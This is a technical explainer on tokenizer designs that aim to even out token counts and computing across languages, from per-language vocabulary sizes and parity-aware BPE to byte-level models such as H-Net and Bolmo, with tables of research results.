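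These repairs matter for security as well as accuracy, because poorly learned tokens and unusual ways of splitting text can weaken a model's safety filters.

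## Designs meant to treat languages more evenly

Replacing problem tokens makes a model more reliable without changing how many tokens a language needs. Other designs try to even out that number across languages, or the work a model does for each sentence. They build the vocabulary by a different rule, load only part of it, or do without a fixed vocabulary.

### Why equal training text doesn't give equal token counts

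The tokenizer-training data for a commercial model usually contains far more English than Burmese, which could by itself explain a high token premium for Burmese. Arnett et al. removed this imbalance by training separate tokenizers for 97 languages, about 7,000 in all. In the main comparison, every language had 300 megabytes of training text and the same vocabulary size. The number of tokens for the same translated sentences still varied widely across languages.

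Token counts differ between languages partly because some languages use more spaces than others. Most tokenizers never let a token cross a space, so a text needs at least one token per word, however large the vocabulary. One example sentence in Arnett et al. has 44 words in Scottish Gaelic, 43 in English and 28 in Finnish. Even with a token for every Gaelic word, the Gaelic version would take 44 tokens, while the Finnish one could shrink to about 28.

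Chinese has no such lower limit, since one token may cover several words. Its difficulty is the number of characters. Mandarin was among the seven languages with the highest token counts at one or more vocabulary sizes, probably the smaller ones, where single characters leave little room in the vocabulary for words. Across all languages, the number of different characters explained 13 percent of the variation in token counts with a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, but only about 1 percent with 32,768.

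With a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, the share of spaces explained 16 percent of the variation, and the overlap between tokens in the training text and the test sentences explained 24 percent. The overlap result suggested that some languages had less suitable training text. But when Arnett et al. retrained the tokenizers for the seven languages on translated text, token counts fell by only about 1 percent. The overlap may instead reflect how varied a text's tokens are. The three best predictors together explained only 30 percent of the variation.

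### A suitable vocabulary size for each language

Arnett et al. found that larger vocabularies reduced token counts, but the spread in token counts across languages did not differ significantly between their smallest and largest vocabularies. Once a language with many short words gets close to its limit of one token per word, further vocabulary entries save very little.

Giving each language its own vocabulary size worked much better. For each language, Arnett et al. fitted a curve to the token counts at vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 262,144 entries. They chose a target count and used the curve to find the size at which the language should reach it. For example, English, Georgian and Burmese can reach 52,000 tokens for the test sentences, each at a different vocabulary size. With a target of 56,000, the variance between languages was 85 percent lower than when every language had 32,768 entries.

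Some differences remained because not every language can reach every target token count. Telugu, Khmer and German have no token count in common across the vocabulary sizes tested. Each of these tokenizers served only one language. Arnett et al. suggest that a shared vocabulary could do the equivalent by reserving more entries for some languages than for others, but they did not test this. They also trained no language models, so their results cover token counts and not the quality of answers.

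### Tokens that cross spaces

SuperBPE, a method from 2025, allows a single token to span several words. It first trains like ordinary BPE, with spaces as boundaries, until most of the vocabulary is full. It then ignores spaces and fills the rest with longer strings, so "New York" can become a single token. Its developers recommend keeping 180,000 ordinary tokens in a vocabulary of 200,000.

Arnett et al. trained SuperBPE tokenizers for many of the languages they studied, with the same proportion of ordinary tokens. On average, these tokenizers produced fewer tokens than ordinary BPE at every vocabulary size tested.

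Arnett et al. also report that token counts varied less between languages at every vocabulary size, but their statistics don't support this. The ratio of the two methods' variances falls from 2.19 at 65,536 entries to 0.75 at 262,144, so the same method can't have the lower variance at both sizes. The differences at the two largest sizes were not statistically significant. Some SuperBPE training runs also failed, so the test compared 66 to 74 languages for SuperBPE with 97 for the other method.

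There is a better case for combining SuperBPE with a vocabulary size suited to each language. Arnett et al. estimate that nearly all languages could then reach the same token count, somewhere between 48,000 and 57,000, compared with 69,000 for ordinary BPE. They did not train SuperBPE tokenizers with these vocabulary sizes to check the estimate.

SuperBPE lets English tokens span several words by merging across spaces. This offers little benefit for Chinese, because ordinary BPE already joins neighbouring Chinese words, as in DeepSeek's token 他不 ("he doesn't") and Qwen's 是一个 ("is a"). Merging across spaces could still help with mixed text such as 用 Python 写 ("write in Python"), where many writers put spaces around the English name.

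SuperBPE could even raise the Chinese token premium. Suppose a text takes 100 tokens in English and 110 in Chinese. If SuperBPE cuts the English count to 80 and the Chinese count stays at 110, the premium rises from 1.1 to about 1.4. In a shared vocabulary, English phrases would also take up entries that could have gone to Chinese words.

### Adding tokens to a trained model

Developers who start from another company's model can extend its vocabulary. An early example is Chinese-LLaMA (2023), whose developers added Chinese tokens to Meta's Llama. The first Llama had no token for about ten of the characters in an average Chinese sentence. Adding tokens for those characters alone would shorten the sentence by about 20 tokens, a third of the total, and tokens for whole words would shorten it further.

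Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* that simply appending new tokens to a BPE vocabulary can fail because the old merges come first in the list and may use up the pieces a new token needs. In their example, English merges such as e+m break up the Finnish word *aikaisemmin*, so its token never forms even though it is in the vocabulary. Similarly, Qwen's older merge 是一 would keep a new token for 一只猫 ("a cat") from forming in 我是一只猫 ("I am a cat").

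A method that Purason and colleagues published in 2026 avoids this by continuing the original BPE training on text in the new language. Each new merge then combines tokens that the old merges produce. The model still has no embeddings for the new tokens, so developers have to choose starting values for them and train the model further on text that contains the new tokens.

### What a larger vocabulary costs

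Every new token adds a row to the embedding table:

embedding parameters = vocabulary size × embedding width

Signe and colleagues trained models with 2.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings and an embedding width of 3,072. The table shows how many parameters different vocabularies would add to such a model, with one embedding table for both reading and predicting tokens or with a separate table for each.

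| Entries | One table | Two tables | Two tables as a share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 74 million | 147 million | 6% |
| 32,000 | 98 million | 197 million | 7% |
| 128,000 | 393 million | 786 million | 24% |
| 256,000 | 786 million | 1,573 million | 39% |
| 384,000 | 1,180 million | 2,359 million | 49% |

With a vocabulary of 384,000 entries, embeddings would make up nearly half of the model, and most of them would be useless to someone who writes only in Chinese. They would also slow the model down.

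Both drawbacks matter less in large models. According to Signe and colleagues, shrinking a vocabulary from 256,000 to 24,000 entries removes 47 percent of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 10 percent in a 30-billion-parameter model. A large vocabulary is therefore more practical in a large model, though it helps Chinese only if enough of the entries are Chinese.

### Merges for the worst-served language

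Ordinary BPE merges the pair that is most frequent in all the text together, which favours languages with a lot of text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed this rule. Their algorithm needs text labelled by language and a small set of sentences translated into all the languages. It works as follows:

1. Tokenize the translated sentences with the merges learned so far.
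2. Find the language that needs the most tokens for them.
3. Count neighbouring pairs in that language's training text only.
4. Merge the most frequent of these pairs wherever it occurs, in any language, and add the new token to the vocabulary.
5. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

In symbols, the second step chooses the language

ℓ* = argmin CR(ℓ), where CR(ℓ) = number of sentences / number of tokens in language ℓ.

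Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Language | Tokens for the translated sentences | Count of the language's most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 9,000 |
| Chinese | 120 | 4,000 |
| Tamil | 200 | 300 |

Ordinary BPE would merge the English pair. The parity-aware version merges the Tamil pair, although it is 30 times rarer, and continues with Tamil until the Tamil sentences take fewer than 120 tokens. Chinese then has the highest token count, so the next merge is a Chinese pair. Once the Chinese count has fallen to 100 as well, the merges rotate among the three languages.

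The algorithm can keep choosing a language that no longer benefits, for example because nearly all its words are already single tokens. One variant therefore limits how often a language can be chosen among the last 100 merges, to about seven times with 30 languages. A hybrid variant uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the new rule for the second half. Developers without translated sentences can use another variant, which accepts a target for each language instead.

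Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens. The table shows their results for 30 languages and vocabularies of 128,000 entries. The last column is calculated from their compression rates.

| Tokenizer | Gini coefficient | Average tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.064 | 36.4 |
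| Parity-aware | 0.007 | 36.2 |
| Parity-aware, limited repeats | 0.009 | 36.0 |
| Parity-aware, hybrid | 0.015 | 36.0 |
| Parity-aware, targets only | 0.040 | 37.0 |

By the usual definition of the Gini coefficient, the token counts of two randomly chosen languages differed on average by about 13 percent of the mean with ordinary BPE and by 1.4 percent with the parity-aware version. The average number of tokens hardly changed, so the savings for some languages roughly balanced the increases for others. The parity-aware version mainly requires translated sentences, but it still helped with as few as 50.

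To check whether this harms performance, Foroutan and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models and tested them in 22 languages. In Chinese, the model with ordinary BPE answered 38.4 percent of the questions correctly and the one with the hybrid tokenizer answered 38.6 percent, while guessing would score 35 percent. With the hybrid tokenizer, scores were slightly higher in 14 languages and lower in 6, but most of these differences were smaller than the margin of error.

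That is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. The models also used only hybrid tokenizers, not the version with the most even token counts. Meister and colleagues found that shifting tokenizer-training data towards languages with little text can worsen predictions for those languages. Parity-aware BPE changes the merge rule instead of the data, but it also creates tokens that a model may rarely see in training.

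### Two starting tokens for every character

Byte-level BPE starts with three tokens for a Chinese character and one for an English letter. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, replace the bytes with two starting tokens per character in every script. The first identifies a block, such as Latin letters or part of the Chinese characters, and the second identifies the character's position in the block. The encoding has 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens, compared with 256 byte tokens in byte-level BPE.

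Each block holds at most 1,448 characters, so the 98,687 Chinese characters in Unicode need 69 blocks. The wish 大吉大利 ("great luck and great profit") begins as eight tokens instead of twelve. A rare character that never gets its own token takes two tokens, instead of the three or four it would take as single bytes. But a character's block would be a weaker clue to its radical than its first two bytes are, because up to 1,448 characters share a block and only 64 share those bytes.

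Land and Arnett trained multilingual vocabularies with 256,000 merges. They combined the new encoding with GPT-4o's pretokenization and also with their own rule, which splits text where the script changes. The table shows tokens per 1,000 characters before and after merging.

| Language | Bytes, before merging | New encoding, before merging | Bytes, GPT-4 rule | Bytes, GPT-4o rule | New encoding, GPT-4o rule | New encoding, own rule |
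|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,690 | 2,000 | 624 | 626 | 626 | 654 |
| Thai | 2,680 | 2,000 | 426 | 316 | 316 | 336 |
| Hindi | 2,510 | 2,000 | 506 | 325 | 325 | 323 |
| English | 1,010 | 2,000 | 215 | 215 | 215 | 218 |

Chinese starts with a quarter fewer tokens, but this advantage disappears after merging. With a vocabulary this large, BPE turns the common characters and many words into single tokens whatever it started from. Chinese takes almost 5 percent more tokens with Land and Arnett's splitting rule than with the GPT-4 rule. They suspect this is because Chinese web pages, especially spam and advertisements, often mix Chinese with Latin letters and use spaces in unusual places.

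The splitting rule matters much more for Hindi. GPT-4's rule cuts Hindi words at their vowel signs, which raises the token count by more than half. GPT-4o's rule had already fixed this without a new encoding.

Land and Arnett's other proposal also works with ordinary bytes. They prevent BPE from merging part of one character with another character, so a token such as [大 229] can't form. In their single-language tokenizers with GPT-4o's rule, this reduced the average number of tokens that mix whole and partial characters from 5,193 to 183. The total number of tokens fell by less than 1 percent. Thai was the most extreme case, with 42,831 such mixed tokens in a vocabulary of about 64,000 before the change.

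This constraint removes a source of broken characters and has almost no drawbacks. Land and Arnett did not train language models with either change, so the effect of each on the quality of answers is unknown.

### Loading only the languages in use

Signe and colleagues built one large vocabulary from which developers can extract a smaller one for any combination of languages. For example, they can leave out Finnish tokens for a user who writes in Chinese and English. Signe and colleagues also changed how the model trains so that it can work with any of these smaller vocabularies.

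The BPE version adds the languages one after another. The first language gets an ordinary vocabulary of 24,000 tokens. For each later language, the program tokenizes the text with all the merges learned so far, then repeatedly compares the most frequent existing token with the most frequent pair. If the existing token is more frequent, the program adds it to the new language's vocabulary, together with the smaller tokens needed to build it. Otherwise, it merges the pair and adds the result to both the language's vocabulary and the large one. It stops when the language has 24,000 tokens.

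For 21 European languages, this produced 366,208 different tokens, compared with 504,000 if the languages had shared none. The order of the languages made almost no difference.

In a second set of 21 languages, including Telugu and Sinhala, each extracted vocabulary produced a token count within 4 percent of that from a tokenizer built for that language alone. For Telugu, Gemma 3 used 1.6 times as many tokens as a Telugu-only tokenizer, Qwen 3 used 6.3 times as many, and Llama 3 used 7.4 times as many.

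The next table shows how long models of two sizes would take to process the same text, compared with a model with a 24,000-token vocabulary for that language.

| Vocabulary | Text | 0.5 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | English | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 | Telugu | 2.46 | 1.73 |
| Qwen 3 | English | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 | Telugu | 8.18 | 6.56 |
| Modular, all languages loaded | Telugu | 1.58 | 1.07 |
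| Modular, one language loaded | any of those tested | about 1 | about 1 |

Loading fewer languages saves much more time in a small model than in a large one. Using fewer tokens saves time at both sizes, because most of the computation is repeated for each token.

Training was harder than building the vocabulary. Signe and colleagues first trained a model on one language at a time, always with that language's own tokens, so no training text combined tokens from two languages' vocabularies. The model answered questions in single languages as well as an ordinary model but could hardly translate. It scored 1.0 for translating English into Bulgarian, compared with 26.1 for the ordinary model, and its output often mixed languages.

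Adding the vocabularies of other languages to about half of the training batches solved this problem. With two languages added at a time, the Bulgarian score rose to 27.1. The computing time per training step doesn't have to grow with the number of languages, because the software can keep unused embeddings in ordinary memory. In a test, a step took equally long with 21, 100 and 250 languages.

Chinese was not among the languages tested. A Chinese extract of 24,000 tokens would be about as large as the Chinese part of Qwen 3's vocabulary, so it could probably encode Chinese well. The program would need a list of the user's languages in advance, or would have to identify them from the text. Bilingual users would need the vocabularies for both languages, which together would still have far fewer than 250,000 entries.

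### Models that read bytes

A model can also read bytes directly, as Google's ByT5 does. The differences between languages then come from UTF-8 alone. Shan takes 3.9 times as many bytes as English, according to Arnett et al., much less than its token premium of 15 with GPT-4.

A translated sentence takes only about a third as many bytes in Chinese as in Bengali, but the byte sequences are still long. DeepSeek's tokenizer puts about five bytes of Chinese into each token, so a byte model takes about five times as many steps as DeepSeek's model on the same text and, in the standard design, makes about 25 times as many comparisons between positions. ByT5 also lost about as much accuracy as most token-based models in the TokSuite tests of unusual spelling.

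Newer byte models shorten the sequence inside the model. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into segments, a large network processes the segments, and another small network turns the output back into bytes. These models differ mainly in how they choose segment boundaries. SpaceByte cuts at spaces and similar characters, which is an obvious rule for English but not for Chinese. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a separate model to estimate how hard the next byte is to predict, and starts a new segment where the difficulty rises sharply.

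H-Net learns the boundaries together with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, start from the idea that the context changes at a meaningful boundary. The first network turns each byte into a list of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it. The model derives two vectors from this list, q and k, and calculates the probability of a boundary before byte t from their cosine similarity:

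pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

A new segment begins when the probability is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.1, so the segment continues. A similarity of −0.4 gives a probability of 0.7, so a new segment begins.

A yes-or-no decision is hard to train, since a small change in the model usually leaves it the same. H-Net therefore blends the result for an uncertain segment with the results before it:

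result = P × new segment + (1 − P) × previous result

With P = 0.6, the new segment contributes 60 percent. A small change in P now changes the output only slightly, so training can gradually adjust how certain a boundary is. An additional penalty keeps the average segment length near a chosen target, such as six bytes. Without it, the model might make every byte a segment, which saves no computation, or create too few segments and lose information.

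On English, an H-Net with over a billion parameters matched a token-based model that used the same amount of computing and training text. With two stacked levels of segments, it matched a token-based model twice its size. Its lead was larger in Chinese. On XWinograd, a test of which of two things a pronoun refers to, where guessing would score 50 percent, H-Net scored 66.3 percent and the token-based model 59.9.

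That is the clearest gain for Chinese from any of these designs, but it comes from one test on fairly small models. The size of the gain also depends on which tokenizer the design is compared with. A tokenizer with many Chinese words in its vocabulary, like DeepSeek's, would be harder to beat than one that splits many characters into several tokens.

A byte model trained from scratch has to compete with token-based models that companies constantly improve. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted an existing model, the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They trained the new version on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the usual amount. In the first stage, Bolmo learned to reproduce Olmo's behaviour, including its token boundaries. In the second, they trained the whole model on bytes.

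A model has to look ahead in the text to reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries. For example, a tokenizer places a boundary after "Hello Wor" if an exclamation mark follows, but not if "ld" follows. Earlier byte models placed boundaries using only the preceding text. Bolmo also uses the next byte when processing a prompt, and it predicts boundaries along with the bytes when generating text.

Bolmo scored 16.5 percentage points higher than the 7-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer on questions in science and related subjects. It also beat Olmo 3 on questions about the characters in words and scored close to it on most other tests.

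Bolmo keeps part of Olmo's vocabulary. For each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest Olmo token that ends at that byte. At the last byte of 大, it can use Olmo's embedding for the character, if Olmo has one. A conversion like this may therefore preserve some of the original tokenizer's preference for certain languages. Minixhofer and colleagues note that Bolmo could perform as well without these embeddings if its first network were larger.

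The byte version of Qwen3.8, which came from a simpler conversion, is a better guide for Chinese. It copied rare characters almost perfectly but was less accurate than the original about their pronunciation and strokes. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that using bytes shifts the design problem to the model, which has to learn to identify words and word parts by itself.

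### Equal tokens, equal computing, equal quality

These designs make different things equal, and equality in one doesn't guarantee it in another.

| Design | What it makes more equal | What can remain unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size per language | token count | computing per token, since some languages need larger vocabularies |
| SuperBPE | token count, between languages with many and few spaces | the premium for languages without spaces |
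| Added tokens | token count, for the language added | all other languages |
| Parity-aware BPE | token count | quality, where a language has little training text |
| Script-based encoding | starting tokens per character | token count, since languages need different numbers of characters |
| Modular tokenizers | token count and computing | quality, where a language has little training text |
| ByT5 | access to the vocabulary | sequence length |
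| H-Net and Bolmo | freedom from fixed token boundaries | number of segments per sentence |

Customers who pay by the token need only an equal token count across languages. Parity-aware BPE is the most direct way to achieve this, and it can serve all customers with one vocabulary. Vocabulary size also matters to someone running a small model on a phone or laptop, and a modular tokenizer reduces both the vocabulary size and the token count.

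H-Net targets an average number of bytes per segment. If every language had segments of six bytes, a translated sentence would need about 21 segments in Chinese and 59 in Bengali. H-Net can use longer segments for Bengali, but it has no rule that evens out the counts between languages. MAGNET, a byte model from 2024, addresses this by learning separate boundary rules for different scripts, which made segment counts more even, according to Arnett et al.

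None of the designs directly aims at equal quality across languages. Using fewer tokens may even reduce quality, because the model then does less computation for the same content. Arnett et al. raise this concern about SuperBPE. For a language with little text online, evening out token counts lowers the price of an answer, but the model still has little text to learn from.
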